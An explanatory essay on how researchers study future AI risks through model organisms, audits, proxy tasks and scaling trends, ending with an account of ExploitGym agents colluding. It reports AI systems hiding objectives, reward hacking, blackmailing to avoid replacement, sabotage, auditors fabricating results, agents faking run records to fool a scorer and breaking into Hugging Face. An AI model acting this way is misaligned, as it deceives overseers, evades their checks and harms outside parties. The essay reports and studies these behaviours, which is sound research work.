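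Theoretical work has since clarified when the method should succeed. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) derives limits on the student's errors in classification tasks. The method needs a fairly accurate supervisor whose confidence matches its accuracy, and the student must not train on the supervisor's labels for too long. For tasks with numerical answers, the paper proves that under certain assumptions the student beats its supervisor by at least as much as the two disagree. Later experiments, including those in *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025), kept the same three steps and measure.

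### Models with a planted flaw

Sandwiching and weak-to-strong training both reproduce a gap in ability between supervisor and model, but neither includes a model that conceals something. To study concealment, researchers build model organisms, which are models they have deliberately given a flaw. The name comes from biology, where researchers study fruit flies and mice to learn about other animals. Because researchers know what the flaw is, they can check whether a method finds or removes it.

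In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues describe a model organism that they built at Anthropic. Its hidden objective was to do whatever it believed reward models score highly, even when users would not want it. They created it in stages:

1. They wrote a list of 52 fictional errors that reward models supposedly make. For example, reward models were meant to like recipes that contain chocolate, however unsuitable, and to dislike advice to see a doctor.
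2. They trained a language model on made-up articles, memos and research abstracts that presented these errors as real.
3. They trained it to exploit 47 of the errors, and held back the other five.
4. They trained it not to admit what it was doing.

The model began to exploit the five errors that they had held back, although nothing in its training had rewarded it for doing so. It also exploited new errors that it had just read about in a prompt. This is good evidence that it had learned a general objective and not just 47 separate habits.

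Four teams who knew nothing about the objective then investigated the model. The three teams with access to the model and its training data all discovered the objective, but the fourth, which could only send the model messages, did not. The successful teams all found the small set of documents about reward models' errors. The fastest team used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks down a network's internal activity into separate features, each of which will ideally match a recognisable idea. Marks and colleagues later found that a simpler method, searching the training data by meaning, could have led to the same solution.

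They pointed out that the documents may have made the game unrealistically easy. A real system might pick up an objective from influences spread throughout its training, with no document that states it. Training the model to hide its objective, on the other hand, may have made the game unrealistically hard. Only four teams played, and they varied a lot in size and experience, so the game is weak evidence of which methods work best.

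#### Larger tests

Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, released a version of this model that anyone can study. In March 2026, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, introduced 56 models, made by using four kinds of training to plant each of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or secret loyalty to a country. They had an AI agent investigate each model repeatedly with 13 sets of tools. The agent could make up to ten guesses at the end of each investigation, and succeeded if any of them was right.

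With ordinary conversation alone, the agent succeeded about 37 percent of the time. The best tools, which had a second model write many varied prompts for the model under investigation, raised this to just over 50 percent. Tools for examining a model's internals were less successful overall. But when a model quietly argued against regulating AI, the agent never found the behaviour through conversation and found it 88 percent of the time with one of these tools.

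Some tools produced useful evidence that the agent failed to use. It might try a tool only a few times, follow a false lead, or see the hidden behaviour without recognising it as its target. So a tool that works well in isolation may not help an investigation much.

Anthropic has also tested the checks it runs before releasing a model. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, gave a person and an auditing agent two harmless models and three that Anthropic had trained to sabotage the company. The auditors identified all three saboteurs and flagged neither of the harmless models. But the saboteurs had not been trained to hide what they were doing, so the result is reassuring only about open sabotage.

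#### Misalignment that nobody planted

In 2025 Anthropic researchers also studied misalignment that arose from reward hacking. According to Hubinger, they found that models that learned to cheat in the environments Anthropic uses to train its products could become seriously misaligned in other ways that nobody had chosen. This is closer to how people expect a future system to go wrong, because the problem came from ordinary training.

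The drawback of this realism is that researchers no longer know exactly what there is to find. Hubinger sees model organisms as a testing ground for such cases. He says researchers have already learned from them how important inoculation prompting is. This means telling a model during training that a particular shortcut is acceptable there, so that taking it doesn't teach the model to misbehave more generally.

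Hubinger still considers everything found so far to be the easy version of the problem. The misaligned models wrote out their reasoning, and people could easily see that something was wrong. He is more worried about training on long real-world tasks, such as running a business, where a model does better by gathering money and influence. He thinks researchers can probably build model organisms of this problem now, before it arises in practice.

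He also sees a positive use for Marks and colleagues' method. They described a character with many traits and trained the model on some of them, and the model picked up the rest without further training. Developers could perhaps describe a well-behaved AI in the same way, train a model on the traits that are easiest to check, and hope that it acquires the others.

Hubinger suspects that if people can't judge whether the finished system is aligned, their best evidence about a training method will come from first testing it on model organisms. How closely the flaws planted in them resemble real ones would then matter a great deal, because people might not discover a mistake about the resemblance until the system was in use.

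### North Stars and proxy tasks

In December 2025, Neel Nanda and colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team proposed a way of choosing stand-ins. They wrote in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that the team had stopped trying to work out everything that happens inside a neural network. The team would instead work on specific problems that might matter for AGI and measure its progress with experiments.

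Under their method, a project needs a "North Star", which is a meaningful step towards making AGI go well, and a "proxy task", which researchers can try now and get a clear result from. For example, if the North Star is to identify hidden goals in powerful future systems, the proxy task could be to find the goal of a model organism without being told what it is, as the teams in the auditing game did. If the North Star is to stop models behaving differently in tests, the proxy task could be to suppress a current model's evaluation awareness, which is its recognition that it is being tested.

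To choose a proxy task, researchers should imagine that they have succeeded at it and ask whether they would then believe they had made progress towards the North Star. If not, they need a different task. Nanda and colleagues thought they had wasted a good deal of time by failing to ask this.

#### What went wrong with sparse autoencoders

The team had spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, hoping they would turn any activity inside a network into something people could understand. It measured progress by how accurately the autoencoders could reproduce the original activity with only a few features active at once, and its scores improved.

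Nobody knew what the scores meant. A perfect score would have been wonderful but was very unlikely, and the researchers couldn't say how much error was acceptable or what a slightly lower error would make possible. In the terms of their later test, they could succeed at the task without learning whether they were closer to the goal.

Researchers learned more about sparse autoencoders by using them on specific tasks. They had predicted, for instance, that a classifier built on sparse-autoencoder features would perform better on unfamiliar data, but this was mostly false. Sparse autoencoders also worked poorly for removing knowledge from models. When Anthropic suppressed evaluation awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5, a much simpler method worked at least as well as sparse autoencoders.

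Sparse autoencoders did prove useful for discovering things nobody had thought to look for. In one project, researchers studying false answers found features that seemed to be active when the model recognised a name. When they tested this by artificially changing the features, the model invented facts about unfamiliar people or said it didn't know the answers to easy questions. Nanda and colleagues count this as a proxy task too, because the researchers' prediction about the model's behaviour could have been wrong.

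The team decided that the tool was useful, but not enough to justify the effort the field was putting into it. The team doubted it could have reached this conclusion with any confidence from the original scores. This is a strong argument for testing a tool on tasks, although it doesn't show that success on today's tasks will carry over to AGI.

#### Simple methods first

Nanda and colleagues also advise researchers to try the simplest methods before inventing new ones. In their study of Gemini and the shutdown warning, for example, it was enough to read the model's reasoning and reword its instructions.

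For more open-ended projects, they recommend setting a time limit, often about two weeks, and then looking for a task that would show whether the findings are real. Researchers can continue after that, but they should decide to do so deliberately.

### Optimising for the proxy

The most familiar objection to proxy tasks is that researchers will get good at the task without making progress on the goal. Nanda and colleagues give the example of a lie detector that only catches models that write something like "I should lie now". It could score very well on a test made up of such cases and still miss any model that lies without saying so.

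This is much the same problem as reward hacking, except that the researchers, rather than a model, are optimizing for a misleading score. It can happen even to careful researchers. Burns and colleagues, for example, checked their methods against the correct answers many times while improving them. To reduce the risk of fitting their methods to those particular tests, they held back GPT-4 and about half of the language tasks. That guards against methods that work only on familiar examples, but all the reserved tasks still differ from the superhuman case in the ways they listed.

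Nanda and colleagues recommend that researchers keep looking for ways the proxy could differ from the goal, try their methods on different data, and drop a task once it stops being informative. In some cases they would rather wait before building a stand-in. For example, future models may reason in strings of numbers instead of words, which would make deception harder to spot. They consider this problem extremely important, but think nobody knows enough about such models yet to build a useful stand-in.

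Another objection is that AGI may be nothing like a language model. The team replies that this would count against almost all experimental safety research, not just its own. It expects the first truly dangerous systems to be fairly similar to current ones if they arrive soon. The case for proxy tasks therefore depends partly on the assumption behind prosaic alignment, that developers will build AGI with known techniques.

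### Planted and natural flaws

Another worry, specific to model organisms, is that researchers who plant a flaw and then find it may have shown only that they can find the kinds of flaws they know how to plant.

*AuditBench* provides some evidence for this. Sheshadri and colleagues planted each behaviour in two ways, by training models on conversations that showed it or on documents that described it. Before concealment training, the models trained on documents admitted to the behaviour on about 51 percent of test questions, compared with about 9 percent for those trained on conversations. Concealment training reduced both figures to 2 percent or less, but the agent still found the behaviour much more easily in the models trained on documents. Since the method of planting a behaviour makes this much difference, a flaw that arises naturally could differ from both kinds of planted behaviour.

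Nanda and colleagues share some of this concern. They were impressed by the auditing game, but noted that some winning solutions amounted to a sophisticated search of the training data, which they doubted would work on a real case. They prefer model organisms that reproduce one specific property to attempts to build a general model of a misaligned future AI. They also warn that exploring a model organism out of curiosity can easily lead to studying oddities that exist nowhere else.

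*AuditBench* plants the same behaviour in several ways, so researchers can at least see which detection methods depend on how the flaw got there. They can also compare their results with cases like the misalignment that grew out of reward hacking. Neither precaution covers a well-hidden flaw that nobody has yet seen. But if researchers tested detection methods only on natural cases, they could not tell whether a method that found nothing had missed a flaw or there was none to find.

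### Aiming too low

Richard Ngo objected to Nanda's approach for almost the opposite reason. In a comment on the essay, he argued that asking how each project will help, and expecting it to help within ten years, steers people away from important science. Newton and Darwin could not have predicted how their theories would change the world, especially before they had developed them.

He also complained that large parts of AI safety were no longer trying to solve alignment, and that much of the field was producing evidence to persuade politicians. He later clarified that the essay was not a central example of this, but he thought a goal like getting models to behave the same way in tests could drift in that direction.

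Rohin Shah, who co-wrote Google DeepMind's plan for AGI safety, replied that the vast majority of the world's progress comes from incremental work. He thought methods such as monitoring models' written reasoning could determine whether a catastrophe happens, though researchers might not be able to tell beforehand that they had succeeded.

Ngo wants research that tries to understand something fundamental about intelligence, partly because people would know in advance if it worked. He agreed that engineering might reduce the risk, but only if people got lucky, and thought it could easily do harm too. Shah accepted that any such work might backfire, but expected it to reduce risk substantially overall. More experiments on stand-ins would not easily settle this disagreement, because Ngo thinks they can't provide the kind of assurance he wants.

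Some good research has begun without a proxy task. Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic, which did the work on Claude Sonnet 4.5, usually starts with an interesting question and explores freely. In one project, the researchers wanted to find out what the "assistant" character in a chatbot is. They spent a month or two without a clear goal before they found a pattern of internal activity that seemed to correspond to it. They thought of practical tests only after that, such as whether strengthening the pattern makes a model harder to trick into breaking its rules. Lindsey finds such tests useful for confirming a result but not much help in finding one.

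Nanda and colleagues attribute this success partly to unusually good judgement and partly to early access to new models, where there is a lot to discover. They doubt most researchers can count on either. They accept that undirected research may produce the biggest breakthroughs and that some of the field should pursue it. But they think too many people already do because they enjoy it. Team members disagree about how much undirected research there should be.

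## Trends across model sizes and generations

Most experiments on stand-ins for future systems describe only the models available at the time. To find out how a safety property is changing, researchers can measure it across a series of models, fit a curve to the results, and extrapolate to models nobody has built yet. The series can consist of models of increasing size, successive releases, or checkpoints from a single training run.

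Projecting trends to later models is a method from capabilities research, where simple curves called scaling laws have been good at predicting how language models improve with size, data and computing power. The method is attractive for safety research because it produces a number that tests on later models can prove wrong. But a projection can fail even if the curve fits every measurement so far. The score may stop measuring what people care about, or later models may start doing something that none of the measured ones could do.

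### A true score that rises and then falls

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how a reward model's score diverges from the human judgement it is meant to represent. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the reward model approximates that judgement imperfectly, so if training pushes a chatbot's score high enough, its answers will eventually get worse. Researchers call this over-optimisation.

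Gao and colleagues needed far more judgements than they could afford to buy from people, so they treated the scores of a reward model with 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network) as the truth. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, to imitate it. They then chose answers that a smaller model scored highly and checked what happened to the larger model's score.

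The simplest way to do this is best-of-*n* sampling, in which a language model writes *n* answers and the reward model picks its favourite. The larger *n* is, the less the chosen answers resemble what the language model would usually write. Gao and colleagues measured this change with *d*, the square root of the KL divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. For best-of-*n* sampling, *d*² = ln *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*. The true score followed a simple formula:

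*R* = *d*(*a* − *bd*)

Here *a* sets how fast the score rises at first, and *b* how quickly the gains run out. With *a* = 1 and *b* = 0.1, which are made-up values, the formula gives:

| *d* | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 8 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True score | 0 | 0.9 | 1.6 | 2.1 | 2.4 | 2.5 | 2.4 | 1.6 | 0 |

The score peaks at *d* = *a*/2*b* = 5. At *d* = *a*/*b* = 10, the chosen answers are no better than the language model's ordinary ones, and beyond that they are worse. In the real best-of-*n* experiments, *d* reached only about 3.2, with 60,000 answers to choose from, and the score had already begun to decline by then.

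Somebody who stopped measuring at *d* = 3 would have seen the score go up every time, though the shrinking gains (0.9, then 0.7, then 0.5) would have been a clue that it might later fall. Gao and colleagues showed that such clues can be enough to predict later results. They chose their formula using experiments with up to 1,000 answers, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. But they could see the true score, while developers usually see only the reward model's score, which kept rising roughly in proportion to *d* as the true score fell.

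Random error explains part of the gap between the reward model's score and the true score. If the reward model's score is an answer's quality plus some noise, the highest-scoring answer is likely to owe part of its score to noise. If quality has four times the variance of the noise, about four-fifths of any gain in the score reflects better quality. Such noise makes the true score rise more slowly but can't make it fall. The true score falls when the reward model misjudges unusual answers. It might learn from ordinary answers that longer ones are better, and keep favouring length when answers have become far too long. Gao and colleagues thought this was the main cause of the decline. This effect weakened smoothly as the reward models grew, which is encouraging.

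For reinforcement learning rather than best-of-*n* sampling, the formula was *d*(*a* − *b* ln *d*), which also rises and then falls. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that this formula also fits training methods with no separate reward model, although a quadratic in *d* fitted about as well. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) points out that Gao and colleagues had not found an equally clean rule for how the amount of preference data matters.

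Whether more capable chatbots over-optimise more matters a great deal for AGI. Gao and colleagues tried two sizes, with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters, and found that the true score peaked at almost the same distance for both. That is reassuring, but two sizes are too few to establish a trend. Neither model could deliberately manipulate the reward model, but Gao and colleagues expected that some future system might, and warned that their scaling laws could then break down.

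A 2022 study by Alexander Pan, Kush Bhatia and Jacob Steinhardt found sharp changes in behaviour as agents became more capable. In one simulation, the designers want short journeys for everyone but reward an AI-controlled car for the average speed of traffic on a motorway. Less capable agents learned to help traffic merge smoothly, but more capable ones learned to block the slip road, which kept the motorway fast and left the other cars waiting. The reward kept improving with capability, while the outcome suddenly got much worse.

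### Whether abilities appear suddenly

In a series of essays in January 2022, Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, had made a general case for expecting such surprises. He took the title, "More Is Different", from a 1972 article by the physicist Philip Anderson. A small amount of uranium does nothing remarkable, but enough of it packed closely together starts a chain reaction, and Steinhardt thought machine learning was similar. GPT-3, for example, could learn a new task from a few examples in its prompt, although nobody had trained it specifically to do that and smaller models were poor at it.

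He concluded that current trends were an unreliable guide to future systems, and that researchers should also use thought experiments about very capable ones. But he still saw value in experiments on present systems, and argued in another essay in the series that empirical findings often hold surprisingly far beyond the systems they came from, even across sudden changes. For instance, image classifiers have remained vulnerable to tiny, carefully chosen changes in a picture through many generations of design. In his view, researchers have to work out which part of a finding will generalise and what could stop it.

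How often abilities really appear suddenly is disputed. Jason Wei and colleagues collected many examples in 2022 of tasks on which small language models did no better than chance and large ones did well. In 2023 Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues replied that much of the suddenness came from the way researchers scored the tasks. Suppose a model has to get all ten digits of a sum right, and its accuracy on each digit improves steadily with size:

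| Accuracy on each digit | 50% | 80% | 95% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All ten digits right | 0.1% | 11% | 60% | 90% |

The top row rises steadily, while the bottom row stays near zero and then increases sharply. Someone who measured accuracy on individual digits could have predicted the improvement.

Measuring individual steps is good advice for forecasters, but it doesn't remove the danger. If a cyberattack takes ten steps, the harm depends on whether all ten succeed. Researchers also have to know in advance which steps to measure, which is easy for addition but much harder for an ability nobody has thought of.

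### Forecasting rare behaviour

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) applied the same idea to failures too rare to show up in tests. A model that misbehaves once in a million answers will almost certainly pass a test of 1,000 questions, but it will misbehave about 1,000 times in a billion answers. A test that only records whether each answer was harmful gives no warning of this.

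Jones and colleagues instead estimated each prompt's elicitation probability, which is the chance that an answer to that prompt shows the behaviour. Many prompts that the model seems to refuse have a small chance of producing it. For most of their experiments, they calculated the model's probability of writing a particular harmful text, which takes much less computation than generating millions of answers. They found that if *p* is the elicitation probability of the most dangerous 1 in *n* prompts, −log *p* shrinks by about the same factor each time *n* grows tenfold.

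Here is an invented example, in which the first two rows come from a test of 1,000 prompts and the others are forecasts:

| Most dangerous | Elicitation probability | −log₁₀ *p* |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 prompts | 1 in 1,000,000 | 6 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 4 |
| 1 in 10,000 | about 1 in 460 | 2.67 |
| 1 in 100,000 | about 1 in 60 | 1.78 |

The last column falls by a third at each step. The test would probably produce no harmful answers, but the forecast is that a release to many users would soon produce some. In practice, Jones and colleagues fitted a line to the ten highest-scoring prompts in each test instead of just two points.

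The researchers tested this method on requests for instructions for making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 prompts to predict how dangerous the worst of 90,000 would be, 86 percent of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value. Their method underestimated the danger 34 percent of the time, compared with 72 percent for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the prompts. Underestimates are the more serious error because they can lead a developer to release an unsafe model.

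A factor of ten is a wide margin, but this is one of the clearest successes for extrapolation in AI safety. It works partly because the model and the source of the prompts stay the same between the test and the forecast, and only the number of prompts grows. Jones and colleagues make this assumption explicitly. The forecast doesn't cover an attacker who invents a new kind of prompt, or the next model.

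### Safety benchmarks that track capability

Another difficulty in projecting a safety score across models is that they usually differ in capability too. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) asked how much of the apparent progress on safety is really progress on capability. They use "safetywashing" to mean presenting capability gains as safety gains, intentionally or not.

They first gave each of 26 chat models a capability score based on a dozen tests of knowledge and reasoning. They combined the test results using principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combination along which the models vary most. This combination accounted for about 71 percent of the variation. They then ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark, scored so that higher meant safer, and calculated how closely the rankings agreed. A correlation of 100 percent means the two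 rankings are in the same order, and −100 percent means they are in reverse order.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | understanding long texts, used in research on scalable oversight | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | recognising what people consider wrong | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | giving answers people would prefer | 78.7% |
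| Discrim-Eval | treating groups equally in decisions | 33.2% |
| Calibration error | matching confidence to accuracy | 20.1% |
| Human jailbreaks | resisting prompts written to get round safety training | −31.4% |
| MACHIAVELLI | behaving ethically in text adventure games | −49.9% |
| Sycophancy | not just repeating the user's opinion | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biosecurity | lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

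For comparison, the capability tests correlated with one another at 67.5 percent on average. Around half of the safety benchmarks correlated strongly with capability, so a company could improve its results on them just by training a bigger model.

How closely a metric tracks accuracy across language models can depend on its formula. Suppose one forecaster always says 60 percent and is right 60 percent of the time, while another always says 90 percent and is right 90 percent of the time. Both are perfectly calibrated, but their Brier scores, a common measure of forecasting in which lower is better, would be 0.24 and 0.09, because the Brier score also rewards being right more often. Ren and colleagues found a 95.5 percent correlation between the Brier score and accuracy across language models, compared with 20.1 percent for calibration error alone.

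Ren and colleagues concluded that safety researchers should work on problems that persist or get worse as models improve, because problems that shrink will probably do so without their help. This approach is useful for connecting present systems with future ones, because a researcher can check the trend before starting. Ren and colleagues trusted such measurements far more than verbal arguments, and called alignment theory a counterproductive guide to machine learning research.

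A strong correlation between capability and safety scores doesn't prove that capability improves the scores, because developers who can afford a lot of computing power can also afford a lot of safety training. Ren and colleagues partly addressed this by looking at models with no chat training. Among these models, the correlation for TruthfulQA was still about 70 percent, and larger models were still more sycophantic.

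A benchmark can also be useful for comparing methods even if it is a poor way to compare models. Bowman and colleagues used QuALITY in their experiment on scalable oversight, but they were interested in how much better people did with a chatbot than people or the chatbot did alone. A stronger chatbot would not necessarily increase that difference. Ren and colleagues anticipated this objection and replied that researchers often start by holding the model constant and later drift into comparing raw scores.

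The correlations may not last. Ren and colleagues suspected that two of the benchmarks, one for text and one for images, measured something distinct in earlier models but later became hard to distinguish from general performance. A problem that seems to be disappearing might also return in a form the benchmark doesn't cover. And not every desirable property follows automatically from capability, as Rabanser and colleagues found with reliability.

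### Falling misalignment scores

Jan Leike, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, argued in *Alignment is not solved* in January 2026 that alignment increasingly looked solvable, partly because newer models had done much better in automated audits. In these audits, one model plays out a scenario and tries to get the tested model to misbehave, for example by telling it that it will be shut down unless it harms someone. Another model then reads the transcript and judges what happened.

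By this measure, Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, was much more aligned than the Claude models released that May, and Opus 4.5 improved on it in November. OpenAI's and Google's models improved at around the same time. Leike reported that one serious problem, in which agents did things such as blackmailing people to avoid being replaced, fell to essentially zero after Anthropic added fairly simple training data.

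The trend had looked worse earlier that year. Companies were greatly increasing reinforcement learning, and some of the resulting models cheated on coding tests or lied a lot. Leike wrote a worried internal memo about it, which he says did not age well. Extrapolating from those models would have produced too pessimistic a forecast. They also suggest that capability alone did not drive the later improvement, since they were more capable than their predecessors but behaved worse.

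Leike was cautious about extending this to superintelligence. He described current alignment work as "on easy mode" because people can still read and understand what models produce. Once they can't, he expects improving a model to feel like raising a score on a test that nobody can look at or fully trust. A developer who saw only the reward model's score in Gao and colleagues' experiment would be in a similar position.

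Some of this may already apply. Anthropic uses the audits to decide which problems to fix, so its developers are optimising for the audit score, though much less intensively than reinforcement learning optimises for a reward. A model might also behave better because it recognises the test. Leike's team removed training data that had made Opus 4.5 more likely to recognise tests, and the resulting model was both less aware of being tested and less misaligned. He concluded that this awareness was a minor factor in the trend, at least for Anthropic's models.

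Rosu and Wang (2026), in *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, note that current auditors often create unrealistic scenarios and largely fail against models trained to resist them. When they first trained an auditor to find more problems, it learned to fabricate alarming results or state conclusions it hadn't established. They got better results by having a judge compare pairs of investigations and by including harmless models in the training. Their small auditor then performed as well as a much larger model.

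Better auditors make trends across model generations harder to measure. An old auditor may be too weak to catch problems in a new model, but if developers switch to a stronger one, they have to rerun it on the old models before they can compare scores.

### Barak's four graphs

In early 2026 Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at OpenAI, drew a graph in which models become more aligned as they become more capable. He called it a fake graph, because it contained no measurements and was only meant to show his view of the situation. After readers objected, he drew more to represent the disagreement:

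- In graph A, alignment improves with capability. Tests miss some problems, but only up to a limit.
- In graph B, alignment deteriorates, and developers can see it happening.
- In graph C, alignment improves for now, but more capable models will develop long-term goals of their own and hide them well enough that nobody notices.
- In graph D, models already have such goals and are hiding them.

Barak thought graph A was right so far, but that developers had to keep watching for graph B. He based this partly on tests and partly on what people saw when they used the models. He also pointed out that researchers had seen little sign of models pursuing secret goals or colluding, which means developers can use one model to monitor another.

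Graphs A, C and D all predict the good audit results of 2025, so those results don't show which is right. One critic said it was frightening that senior researchers seemed not to distinguish detected misalignment from actual misalignment. He compared the tests to someone in the 1600s putting a tiny shaving of iron on a balance, seeing it read zero, and concluding that an atom of iron weighs less than some minute amount. The balance may not be sensitive enough to register the shaving. He admitted he didn't know what evidence would convince him that a model was aligned, apart from running a superintelligence for a century without disaster.

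This is a fair point about what a clean test proves, but the trend is still some evidence. If an imperfect test finds fewer problems in each new model, there probably are fewer, unless the models have become better at hiding them, which is the main point in dispute. Another critic argued that companies will keep fixing whatever misalignment they can see, so their models will come to look aligned whether or not they are. He also doubted that graph B could last, since a company that saw obvious problems would be under great pressure to get rid of them.

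Critics also objected to treating the absence of secret scheming as a trend. According to most arguments that AI would scheme, it would begin once models were capable enough, so low rates in weaker models are to be expected. One commenter suggested breaking the rate down into factors, including whether the model has misaligned goals, resists correction, can get around its safeguards, and understands its own position. If scheming requires all four, its rate could be roughly their product. With three factors at 0.5 and the last at 0.001, the product is about 0.0001. If the last rises to 0.5, the product becomes about 0.06, or 500 times higher. On this view, researchers should track each factor and worry if several are rising, even while scheming stays rare. Barak wasn't sure he agreed with the breakdown, because by scheming he meant covertly pursuing goals unrelated to the prompt.

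Even the trend in graph A may not be good enough. A commenter asked about the scale of the vertical axis, since capability grows multiplicatively and a steady, additive improvement in alignment might not keep up. Barak agreed that some kind of logarithmic scale might make sense, because the chance of error should fall by some factor with each tenfold increase in capability. Suppose a model takes a million important actions and gets 1 in 10,000 badly wrong, which makes 100 serious errors. If its successor is twice as reliable but takes ten times as many such actions, it makes 500 serious errors, though an audit that reports only the error rate would show progress.

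Others thought the graphs measured the wrong thing, because a model that follows its users' instructions well could still be a very poor basis for a superintelligence.

### Reward-seeking during training

Better evidence about which graph is right would require tests that distinguish good motives from good behaviour. Researchers at OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, tried to build such a test in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026). It was meant to show whether a model does what its developers intend or what it believes its grader, the program that scores it in training, will reward. The two kinds of model behave identically whenever the grader rewards what the developers want, so ordinary tests can't tell them apart.

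Their method changes what the model believes about the grader:

1. They write thousands of made-up articles, memos and other documents. In one set, the grader prefers one style of computer code and users prefer another. In the other set, the preferences are the other way round.
2. They train one copy of the model on each set.
3. They give both copies the same programming tasks and compare the results. If the copies side with the grader in both cases, the model is seeking reward.

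The documents have to describe two sides that disagree, because in early trials with only one side, models assumed that everyone else wanted the same thing. Højmark and colleagues also tested the method on model organisms trained to please the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, it correctly identified whom each one had been trained to please.

They then applied it to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different stages of a training run that had no safety training. Across 14 coding tests, later versions sided more with the grader against users and developers. Their preferences between the other parties changed comparatively little. In a test of honesty, the model could finish a task only by breaking a promise to its supervisor:

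| | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Difference (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early version, promises broken | 40% | 24% | 16 |
| Late version, promises broken | 87% | 9% | 78 |

The late version of o3 was more honest than the early one when it believed honesty would be rewarded. An audit that gave it this impression would have recorded an improvement in alignment during training, even though the model had become more willing to lie for reward. This doesn't show that the same effect explains the good audit results of 2025. Neither version had the safety training that released models get, and Højmark and colleagues say that their results hold only for the kinds of task they tested.

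It is unclear whether other models follow the same trend. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that Claude Fable 5's unspoken reasoning about graders also grew during training. But vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, tried to repeat the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. That was a course project on a single model, but it is evidence that reinforcement learning doesn't always produce reward-seeking.

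Variety in training might explain the difference. *Physics of RL* used a simple mathematical model to suggest that more varied training favors reward-seeking, the general strategy of working out what the grader wants. This strategy can earn reward in every environment, while a trick such as always adding a particular line of code may work in only one. If developers spread the same amount of training over more environments, each trick gets less practice and reward-seeking gains an advantage. In the model, reward-seeking can become the dominant strategy even if it is very rare at the start, provided that the training is varied enough.

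Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., 2026) introduces trait selection decomposition, a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common, and supports it with experiments in several training set-ups. It also predicts that more varied training, with the same computing power, favours strategies that work in many environments, including seeking reward. Developers could test this by training copies of one model on more and less varied tasks and measuring reward-seeking in each. If the prediction holds, they would have some idea of when a trend in reward-seeking should continue or stop, which they can't learn from a curve fitted to past models.

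## What misbehaviour by current systems shows

Højmark and colleagues had to write thousands of documents to find out whether a model would side with its grader. In July 2026, agents at OpenAI went much further to satisfy a grader, although nobody had set out to test for this. The same month, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real software project during a test by the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI). The OpenAI and Anthropic agents were both being tested for hacking skill, and both acted against people or organisations that had nothing to do with the tests.

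### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must break into a piece of software through one specified weakness and retrieve a hidden string called the flag. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, each of which was supposed to work alone.

*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reconstructs what happened next. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra, who had proposed sandwiching in 2021, work for METR, a research group that evaluates AI systems, and Ryan Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. They spent six days at OpenAI and analysed about 1,300 records of agents' runs, including the reasoning the agents wrote as they worked.

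The ExploitGym benchmark mistakenly includes programs that are impossible to break into through the specified weakness, by one estimate 30 to 40 percent of the total. Agents given these impossible tasks began looking for ways to cheat, and some noticed traces of other agents in a shared software store. One agent turned the store into a message board, where roughly 1,200 agents posted more than 70,000 messages and files over the next five days.

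Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the flag for any task. That would probably have been enough to pass, because OpenAI apparently checked nothing else. But the agents had read the paper describing ExploitGym and concluded that the scorer would also check the record of each run and fail any agent that hadn't found the flag in the intended way. So they spent days trying to make a cheat look legitimate. One agent handed out hundreds of assignments, and others volunteered for experiments that would probably make them fail their own tasks but might help the group learn about the scorer.

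The attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data, grew out of this effort. About 700 agents took part, and one ran its own code on the company's servers. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the scorer worked, since many had already concluded that their task had no legitimate solution. After OpenAI's first account, The Decoder had reported that the agents broke in to steal solutions.

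The agents knew the attack was outside their task and unethical. They joined because they thought it would help the group's research into cheating, and because they tended to help one another. Over 90 percent of the 533 agents already active on the board joined quickly.

At least 96 of the records contained output that an agent had deliberately faked, though all the cases the investigators found were small, obvious tests. When agents wrote about tampering with their records, they wanted to fool the automated scorer. Greenblatt (2026), in a summary with the same title, adds that agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive people. In one of the worst examples, an agent gave a malicious code change a misleading description.

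Roughly 95 percent of the agents in the attack ran on an internal research model, and the rest on the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol. Nobody had planted this behaviour in the internal model for researchers to find, as is done with a model organism. But the investigators couldn't run the model, because OpenAI had deactivated it after the incident. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the investigators' report, and the agreed scope excluded how the behaviour arose in training.

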